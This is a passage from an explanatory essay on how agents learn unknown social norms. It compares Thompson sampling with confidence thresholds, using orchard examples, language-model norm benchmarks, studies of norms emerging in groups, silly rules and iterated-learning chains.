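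Two examples with apples show why the class matters. In the first, anyone may take an apple if enough others surround it, but the newcomer doesn't know how many are enough. It can start with the apples that have the most neighbours and work down until someone punishes it, so a single violation reveals the cut-off. In the second, there are ten orchards, with ten chances to enter each, and at most one orchard is open to newcomers. Never entering means ten missed apples if one orchard is open, and trying every orchard once means ten violations if none is. Either total is the square root of the 100 chances to enter. Choosing the order hardly helps, because a ban on one orchard is little evidence about the others.

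Sampling from the posterior isn't designed to produce tests like these. The newcomer may happen to break one norm at a time, but may just as easily break several at once and be unable to tell which of them hold.

### Asking first

The newcomer may be able to learn whether the ban exists without risking a violation. Suppose, as before, that a resident will answer truthfully and that asking means a loss of 0.2. Over *T* periods at *p* = 0.3, the newcomer expects to lose 0.2 + 0.3*T* if it asks and 2.7 + 0.3*T* if it tests the ban by going in. Asking therefore reduces the expected loss by 2.5, or by 29.5 if the loss from a violation is 100. In general, asking is better than testing whenever the loss from asking is less than *p*(*C* − *b*).

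Asking can also give the newcomer one-sided feedback. If it asks only when it suspects its guess is wrong, it never discovers the mistakes it is confident about. The learner in *Active Imitation Learning with Noisy Guidance* (2020) predicts whether a rough heuristic disagrees with the right answer, and sees the right answer only when it predicts a disagreement. To avoid the same problem, it also checks a random sample of the cases it would otherwise skip. The newcomer can similarly ask at random about some norms it already feels sure of, which helps it find its mistakes and harms nobody.

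Testing norms by breaking them also raises an ethical objection. The calculation counts only the newcomer's losses and gains, but the apples belong to somebody else. Thompson's doctor experiments on patients who need treatment anyway and may benefit from either one, while the orchard's owner gains nothing from the newcomer's test and never agreed to it. Adding the owner's loss to *C* partly answers the objection. If the owner also loses 10, the test is worthwhile only from 9 periods on. But this doesn't show that the newcomer is entitled to make the trade on the owner's behalf. For graver norms, such as one against assault, the objection is overwhelming, since nobody should hit someone to find out whether the community forbids it.

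The newcomer can usually watch or ask instead of running the test. It can also walk slowly towards the orchard with a basket, which makes its intention obvious and gives residents a chance to object before it has taken anything.

Asking residents and watching them can both fail. Residents may recite an official rule that nobody follows, and watching is uninformative if nobody else wants apples. A deliberate violation is easiest to defend when the harm is small and reversible and the newcomer has no other way to find out. Thompson sampling is not limited to such cases. It breaks a norm whenever the draw leaves it out, even if a nearby resident could have answered the question.

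### Two tests of language models

Li and colleagues test language models in NormGym, a simulated community. A red cross publicly marks any agent that breaks the hidden norm, so the model, a newcomer, can learn from other agents' punishments as well as its own. There are 50 arbitrary norms, such as leaving only by the left door, moving only on even-numbered turns or queueing in a zigzag. At least one of the other agents ignores the norm during the 200 learning steps, so the model has violations to observe. Each goal adds 10 to the score, each step subtracts 0.1, and each violation subtracts 20. At every step the model states its best guess at the norm and a confidence between 0 and 1.

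When sanctions are public, the newcomer hardly needs to break the norm itself to learn it. Yet the models learned mainly from their own violations, as if their feedback were much more one-sided than it was. Human participants reported relying mainly on watching others, or on both. The stronger models' beliefs improved quickly over the first 50 steps and then levelled off, although they kept breaking norms and getting punished, so the later violations taught them little.

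The models also ended up believing in many norms that didn't exist. Of the separate rules in Claude Opus 5's final beliefs, 43% were spurious and another 29% repeated the task instructions. It still had the best score of any model, which suggests that obeying false norms did limited damage, and the penalties make that plausible. If avoiding a possible violation takes a ten-step detour, the penalty is 1 for complying and 20 for a violation, so the best threshold for a single decision is 5%.

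Li and colleagues also trained simpler agents by trial and error, for a million steps per norm. Without penalties for violations and collisions, these agents completed 98% to 100% of their goals in the layout they had trained in. With the penalties, they completed 11% to 16%. They waited on about 55% of steps, and in about a fifth of episodes they only waited. The researchers consider this consistent with avoiding penalised violations. The agents' behaviour resembles that of the newcomer that stays out of the orchard for good, but they had taken many random actions during training, so a lack of exploration can't fully explain it.

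NormGym doesn't compare thresholds with sampling or test any other rule for acting on a belief. The models decide for themselves how to use their stated confidence. The benchmark could be adapted to compare the two rules by giving the same recorded guesses and confidences to agents that differ only in the rule they apply. However, its score would favor exploration because it counts only violations in the test episodes. A model could break norms throughout the 200 learning steps without directly lowering its score, even though its instructions say that every violation carries a penalty of 20.

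In *Reading the Room*, Wynn and colleagues have agents discuss exam questions. If the newcomer breaks the hidden norm, the two other agents sanction it by replying only "No response." There are 48 norms, such as including a check mark or replacing "and" with an invented word. A newcomer that only remembered past discussions largely failed to follow them. The researchers then added a component that edits the newcomer's messages to fit the community's norm. With Gemma 4 31B, the best model they used for this, messages followed the norm about 69% of the time on average. Norms that required a simple insertion were much easier to follow than those that required an exact count.

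Here compliance does get a reaction, because the others share their reasoning, but obeying too many norms gets the same reaction. The newcomer that put four markers in every message, when the community enforced only one, received useful replies and had no reason to notice that the other three were unnecessary. It could have found out by leaving two of them out. If the others still replied, the enforced marker would be one of the two it kept, and otherwise it would be one of the two it dropped. One more test like this would identify it. If each marker were equally likely to be the enforced one, the newcomer would lose one reply on average, out of up to 150 rounds of discussion.

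Such a test would have been most useful in the experiment that penalized needless imitation. The newcomer had a 200-word limit, but it kept copying the other agents' long-winded habits, such as opening with a sonnet. With Gemma 4 31B, the newcomer's accuracy and its compliance with the real norm both fell by more than half.

Wynn and colleagues don't test a rule for acting on uncertain beliefs either. The newcomer's chance of only observing a round fell on a fixed schedule, from 100% at the first question to zero at the last, except that the newcomer always took part in the final round of each question. When the researchers made this chance fall at a steady rate in some of the conditions, the newcomer still copied habits along with norms. They leave letting the newcomer choose when to watch and when to take part to future work.

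## What happens when a whole group uses the same rule

In most of the examples so far, the newcomer joins residents who already know the norms. Now suppose everyone in the settlement is a newcomer. Each agent watches the others to find out which norms hold, but the others are only guessing too.

Oldenburg and Tan's agents assume that everyone else knows the norms with certainty. If one agent happens to draw the orchard ban and stays out of the orchard for a while, the others infer that it knows about a ban. An observer that understood the situation would learn nothing from this, because an agent's first draw depends only on its prior. *Agreement and Statistical Efficiency in Bayesian Perception Models* (2022) shows that broadly similar mistakes can do harm elsewhere. It treats two language models as Bayesian agents that communicate, and finds that they do worse than they could if they misunderstand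 how the beliefs are structured.

### From a guess to a shared belief

Suppose a cleaner, a farmer and an egalitarian stand beside the orchard, and each gives the ban a probability of 0.05. At every step, each agent stays out if its draw contains the ban and goes in otherwise. With the numbers used at the start, seeing someone stay out multiplies the odds of a ban by about 1.86, and seeing someone go in multiplies them by about 0.68.

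Only the cleaner draws the ban, and the agents keep their draws for 15 steps. The farmer sees the cleaner stay out 15 times and the egalitarian go in 15 times, which raises the farmer's belief in the ban to 66%. The egalitarian's belief rises to the same level. The cleaner, the only agent that acted on the ban, has only seen the other two go in, so its belief falls almost to zero.

There is a 43% chance that the farmer and the egalitarian both draw the ban next. If they do, and the cleaner goes in, all three agents end the second period about 99% sure of the ban. Each agent's only evidence for it is the others' guesses. But if they now comply, the ban holds and their belief becomes true.

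Three sampling agents try out about ten different norms between them at first, since each agent's first draw contains 3.4 norms on average, while a threshold of 0.95 selects none. Oldenburg and Tan didn't test a group that used a threshold, so its effect on how norms start is inferred here. In the orchard example, all three threshold agents would go in from the first step, and after 15 steps each would be practically certain that there was no ban. Such a group could hardly start a norm against something its members want. It could still pick up norms by accident, as the learner in the passive-learning experiment did with the same threshold. Once an agent's belief in a norm passed 0.95, it would obey at every step, giving the others a steadier signal than a sampling agent does.

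A very low threshold has the opposite effect. If an agent loses 100 times as much by violating a norm as by complying with one, the best threshold for a single decision is 0.01, so every agent obeys all the candidate norms from the start, as far as it can. At the orchard, each agent sees the two others stay out at every step, and within five steps all three are more than 95% sure that entering is banned. A low threshold protects one newcomer among residents who know the norms, but it would lead a group of newcomers to create a ban that nobody wanted.

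### Norms that emerged from nothing

Oldenburg and Tan tested whether norms would emerge in a group of this kind. They put three learners together, one in each role, with no experienced agent to copy. The learners used Thompson sampling and drew a new norm set every 15 steps, an interval the researchers chose to make emergence more robust. Each of the 13 runs lasted 300 steps.

To see whether the learners agreed, the researchers tracked the ordinary average and the geometric mean of their beliefs. If two agents give a norm a probability of 0.99 and the third gives it 0.001, the ordinary average is 0.66, but the geometric mean (the cube root of the three numbers multiplied together) is only about 0.10. The geometric mean is high only when every agent believes in the norm. The ordinary average rose gradually and the geometric mean rose sharply, as they would if some agents were convinced first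 and the rest followed.

These curves cover only the five leading norms among those that ended with a probability of 0.95 or more. They show that the agents all came to accept some of the same norms, but not how many others they tried and dropped.

The appendix lists the ten norms that emerged most often, with frequencies such as "0.61%". These figures look like fractions with a stray percent sign, because 0.61 is close to 8/13 and the other values also match whole numbers of runs. As a percentage, even one run out of 13 would be 7.7%. Two norms appear twice, so the list contains eight different norms. The table gives the higher figure for the two repeated norms.

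| Norm | Printed frequency | Probable number of runs |
|---|---|---|
| Don't move when the river is more than 55% dirty | 0.61% | 8 |
| Don't move when the river is more than 60% dirty | 0.61% | 8 |
| Egalitarians must clean the river when it is more than 30% dirty | 0.61% | 8 |
| Don't move while facing east | 0.46% | 6 |
| Don't step on a cell with a lone apple | 0.38% | 5 |
| Don't step on other people's property | 0.31% | 4 |
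| Don't step on a cell with an apple on other people's property | 0.31% | 4 |
| Don't move while facing west | 0.31% | 4 |

The duty to clean the river is clearly useful, but how it was learned is puzzling, because each run had only one egalitarian and agents don't learn from their own actions. Under the update rule, the cleaner and the farmer could come to believe in this duty, but the egalitarian, the only agent it applied to, had nobody to learn it from. The appendix doesn't define an occurrence, so it is unclear how many agents had to believe in a norm for it to count.

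The bans on moving when the river is dirty are more harmful in a group than they were for the single learner. If the river ever got that dirty, each agent would see the others standing still and become more confident in the ban.

Oldenburg and Tan think many of these norms have no function, probably because their agents treat obeying norms as an end in itself. They expect better norms from agents that are more strategic about which norms they follow. The people in the naming game also settled on an arbitrary convention, but they earned money whenever their names matched, whereas these agents gain nothing by agreeing not to move while facing east.

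### Silly rules

A norm with no function of its own may still help a group. *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield, 2019) calls a rule "silly" if following it has no direct material effect on anyone else, and "important" if it does. Its example comes from an ethnography of the Awá, hunter-gatherers in Brazil. Awá men spend four or more hours a day making and repairing arrows, which they keep warm in smoke and fit only with dark feathers. In one season they used nine of the 402 arrows they carried on nine foraging trips. One man makes much longer arrows with bright feathers. The others mock him, and he is the only man who doesn't socialise with the rest of the village.

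In the researchers' model, belonging to a group is worthwhile only if enough members punish violations, and nobody knows how many do. Each encounter involves a potential violator, a victim, and a bystander who may or may not punish violations. The potential violator complies if the bystander is a punisher. If the rule is important, the victim gains from compliance and loses from a violation. If the rule is silly, the victim has nothing at stake but still learns whether the bystander punishes.

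Silly rules add encounters without replacing important ones. If 95% of encounters involve silly rules, members have 20 chances to learn about each other for every important encounter. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that when members lose nothing by signaling a willingness to punish, a group with enough silly rules can learn almost everything its members need to know before they risk anything important.

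Silly rules can ruin a group when punishers lose something by signalling, as they usually do. If 95% of the rules are silly and a punisher loses 0.02 per encounter, the loss is 0.4 for every important encounter. In simulations of 1,000 groups per setting, groups with many silly rules collapsed quickly at that loss per encounter, while those with the fewest kept their members. When the loss was small enough, the groups with many silly rules did better. They were less likely to fall apart after a false alarm about the number of punishers, and they broke up faster when the number really had fallen too low.

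This defence doesn't cover the norms in the emergence experiment. Nobody punished anyone there, and the agents assumed that the others followed norms, so they had nothing to learn from seeing somebody obey a pointless one. They still had the extra work of turning to face another way before they moved. Oldenburg and Tan cite the work on silly rules, but claim only that their own model offers one explanation of how such norms arise.

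Widespread compliance also doesn't mean that anyone wants a norm. *The seven troubles with norm-compliant robots* draws on work in social science and philosophy showing that people often follow norms they don't endorse. A sampling agent sometimes even follows a norm that it gives only a 5% chance of existing.

### Passing norms to the next generation

Oldenburg and Tan also tested whether norms outlast the agents that practise them. Six agents lived together, two in each role, and each lived for a fixed number of steps. Their ages were staggered so that one died every sixth of a lifespan. A new agent with the same role took its place and started out assigning a probability of 0.05 to every norm. Three experienced agents were present at the start to pass on five norms. All the agents used sampling and drew a new norm set every ten steps.

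The ban on eating too many apples survived even when agents lived for only 50 steps, long enough for five draws. But agents failed to pass on the obligations reliably even with lifespans of 600 steps, and the researchers report that the group collectively forgot every obligation it had started with.

The group therefore lost the norms it most needed. In a separate comparison, total reward kept rising when three experienced agents practised all five norms, but the apple fields dried out rapidly when they practised none. Cleaning the river made a clear difference, while the bans on taking apples from sparse areas had little effect.

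The researchers offer two explanations for the forgetting. The first is that agents rarely see others carry out an obligation. A new cleaner can learn a general prohibition from all five other agents, but can learn a cleaner's duties only from the one other cleaner. This can't be the whole explanation, because the learner in the passive-learning experiment also had only one experienced agent to watch in each role, and it learned most of the norms within 300 steps. A new agent with a 600-step life also had about 300 steps to learn from the older agent in its role, if the two were born half a lifespan apart.

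The experienced agents in that experiment, however, were certain of the norms and never dropped an obligation halfway. This fits the second explanation, that redrawing interrupts long tasks. As with the farmer chasing the cleaner, an agent that must draw an obligation several times in a row to fulfil it is much less likely to do so than the probability it assigns to the obligation. Other agents see the abandoned attempt as evidence that there is no obligation.

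Suppose a new cleaner expects an agent that knows about the obligation to clean the river nine times in ten, and an agent that doesn't know about it to clean two times in ten. Over many observations, the new cleaner's belief in the obligation will tend to rise only if the older cleaner cleans more than 58% of the time. If the older cleaner draws once and acts on the result, its own belief has to be above 58%. If it has to draw the obligation three times in a row before it cleans, its belief has to be above 83%. If its belief is lower than required, the new cleaner comes to believe that the obligation probably doesn't exist, and the next cleaner then sees the river cleaned even less often.

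Redrawing therefore looks like a large part of the problem, and with only two cleaners, nobody else can correct the impression. But Oldenburg and Tan call it only a possible factor. They could have tested this by repeating the experiment with agents that keep an obligation until they fulfil it.

### What happens in a chain of learners

Linguists have studied a similar process, called *iterated learning*, in which people learn a language from others who learned it the same way. Griffiths and Kalish (2007), in *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*, analyse chains of learners who share the same prior. Each learner sees some behaviour from the previous one, updates by Bayes' rule, and produces behaviour for the next.

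If each learner draws a hypothesis from its posterior, the probability that a learner holds a given hypothesis approaches the prior probability of that hypothesis. What the first learner believed makes no difference in the end, and neither does the amount of behaviour that each learner sees. To see why the chain can settle there, suppose one generation holds each hypothesis *h* with its prior probability *P*(*h*). The next generation then sees each possible set of data *d* exactly as often as the shared prior predicts, and holds *h* with probability

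$$\sum_d P(h \mid d)\,P(d) = P(h)$$

so nothing changes from then on. Other starting points move towards the prior because the first learner's belief enters the chain only once, while the prior influences every learner.

The result is different if each learner adopts the most probable hypothesis. *Innateness and culture in the evolution of language* (Kirby, Dowman and Griffiths, 2007) shows that cultural transmission can then magnify a weak bias. An earlier conference paper of the same name, by Dowman, Kirby and Griffiths, gives figures for 256 simple languages. The learners slightly preferred regular languages, and the four completely regular ones had a combined prior probability of 2.3%. When each learner heard ten examples from the previous one, the share of completely regular languages eventually reached 58%. With only three examples, it reached 84%, because learners with little evidence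 rely more on their initial preference.

A two-language example from Griffiths and Kalish can be adapted to the orchard. Each newcomer starts with a 40% probability that the ban holds and sees one action by its predecessor. Half the time the action is uninformative, perhaps because there are no apples to take. The rest of the time, a predecessor who accepts the ban stays out with probability 0.95, and one who rejects it goes in with the same probability. The newcomer's probability for the ban rises to 93% after seeing the predecessor stay out, falls to 3% after seeing it go in, and stays at 40% after an uninformative action.

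The first newcomer learns from someone who accepts the ban. The table gives the probability that later newcomers also accept the ban. The rows for sampling and the most probable hypothesis follow from Griffiths and Kalish's formulas, and the rows for the two thresholds extend the same calculation.

| Rule | 1st newcomer | 2nd | 3rd | 5th | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | 64% | 50% | 44% | 41% | 40% |
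| Most probable hypothesis | 48% | 24% | 13% | 6% | 5% |
| θ = 0.95 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| θ = 0.1 | 98% | 96% | 96% | 96% | 95% |

If newcomers sample, the share who accept the ban ends up equal to its prior probability. Newcomers who choose the most probable hypothesis reject the ban whenever they see nothing informative, so even slight initial doubt reduces the share who accept it to 5%. The result would be the same for any prior between 5% and 50%.

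With a threshold of 0.95, the ban disappears at once, because a single observation can raise a newcomer's belief only to 93%. Two informative avoidances would raise it to more than 99%, so a group with a high threshold can keep a norm its members often see followed, but quickly loses one they rarely see followed. With a threshold of 0.1, newcomers obey unless they have seen someone go in. A suspicion of 40% then keeps the ban in place, and 95% of newcomers obey it.

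Researchers also use this theory to study language models. *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning* (2024) runs chains of this kind to estimate what a model assumes before it sees any data. The method depends on the model answering like a sampler. *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?* (2025) describes a way to tell whether a model's decisions are random or deterministic.

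### Why some norms survived anyway

If the theory of sampling chains applied directly to the transmission experiment, each norm would eventually be in force about 5% of the time, because every new agent starts with a prior of 0.05. The obligations seem to fit this prediction, but the prohibition on eating too many apples doesn't.

One reason may be that the experiment was too short, at only three generational cycles. Griffiths and Kalish found that chains approach the prior more slowly when each learner sees more data. Agents see prohibitions obeyed all the time, so these norms may have been fading too slowly to notice in three cycles. If one new agent in 100 failed to pick up a ban, the ban would still have about an even chance of being in force after 66 generations.

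The theory also assumes that each learner has one teacher, or learns from one randomly chosen member of a very large population. *Iterated learning in populations of Bayesian agents* (Smith, 2009) shows that the result can fail when samplers learn from several people at once. In Smith's model, each learner has to choose one of two grammars, even if it has heard both. With a prior of 0.6 for one grammar and three utterances per learner, 60% of learners end up using that grammar if all three utterances come from one person. If they come from different people, 98% do, as long as more than about 45% of speakers use that grammar at the start. Otherwise the other grammar takes over.

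Learners exaggerate the majority because they treat a mixed sample as if it came from a single grammar. With an error rate of 5%, two utterances from one grammar and one from the other favour the first by 19 to 1 instead of 2 to 1. Oldenburg and Tan's agents likewise assume that everybody follows one shared set of norms.

Under Smith's formula, a norm with a prior of 5% practically dies out if each newcomer sees three actions by different people, even if everyone practised it at first. If each newcomer sees five, about 97% of the population goes on practising it, as long as more than about four in five did at the start. This may explain why the two kinds of norm fared so differently. A new agent sees many people obey a prohibition, but only one or two carry out an obligation, and redrawing makes each of those observations less reliable. The comparison is loose, because Smith's populations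 are infinite and his generations don't overlap. He also notes that more sophisticated learners, who realise that different people may use different grammars, might return to the prior after all.

The norm simulations also violate two other assumptions of Griffiths and Kalish's theory. The theory assumes that learners know how likely each action is under each hypothesis. Agents in the simulations expect others to know the norms and make occasional random errors, but the others are actually unsure of the norms and choose whichever action they value most. The theory also assumes that everyone has the same prior, but the experienced agents started out certain. *Interindividual Variation Refuses to Go Away* reports that, in earlier work on chains of learners with different biases, the strongest biases dominated. The experienced agents may have had this kind of influence at first, but they died,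 and every later agent started with a prior of 5%.

Oldenburg and Tan never compared the two rules in the same setting, so their results don't establish whether a threshold would have preserved the obligations. The threshold learner could watch its teachers for the whole run, while the sampling agents had either no teachers or ones that eventually died. With a threshold of 0.95, a cleaner that was 96% sure of its duty would finish every job and set a good example. But a cleaner that was 90% sure would never start, whereas an equally sure sampling cleaner would at least set out for the river in nine draws out of ten.
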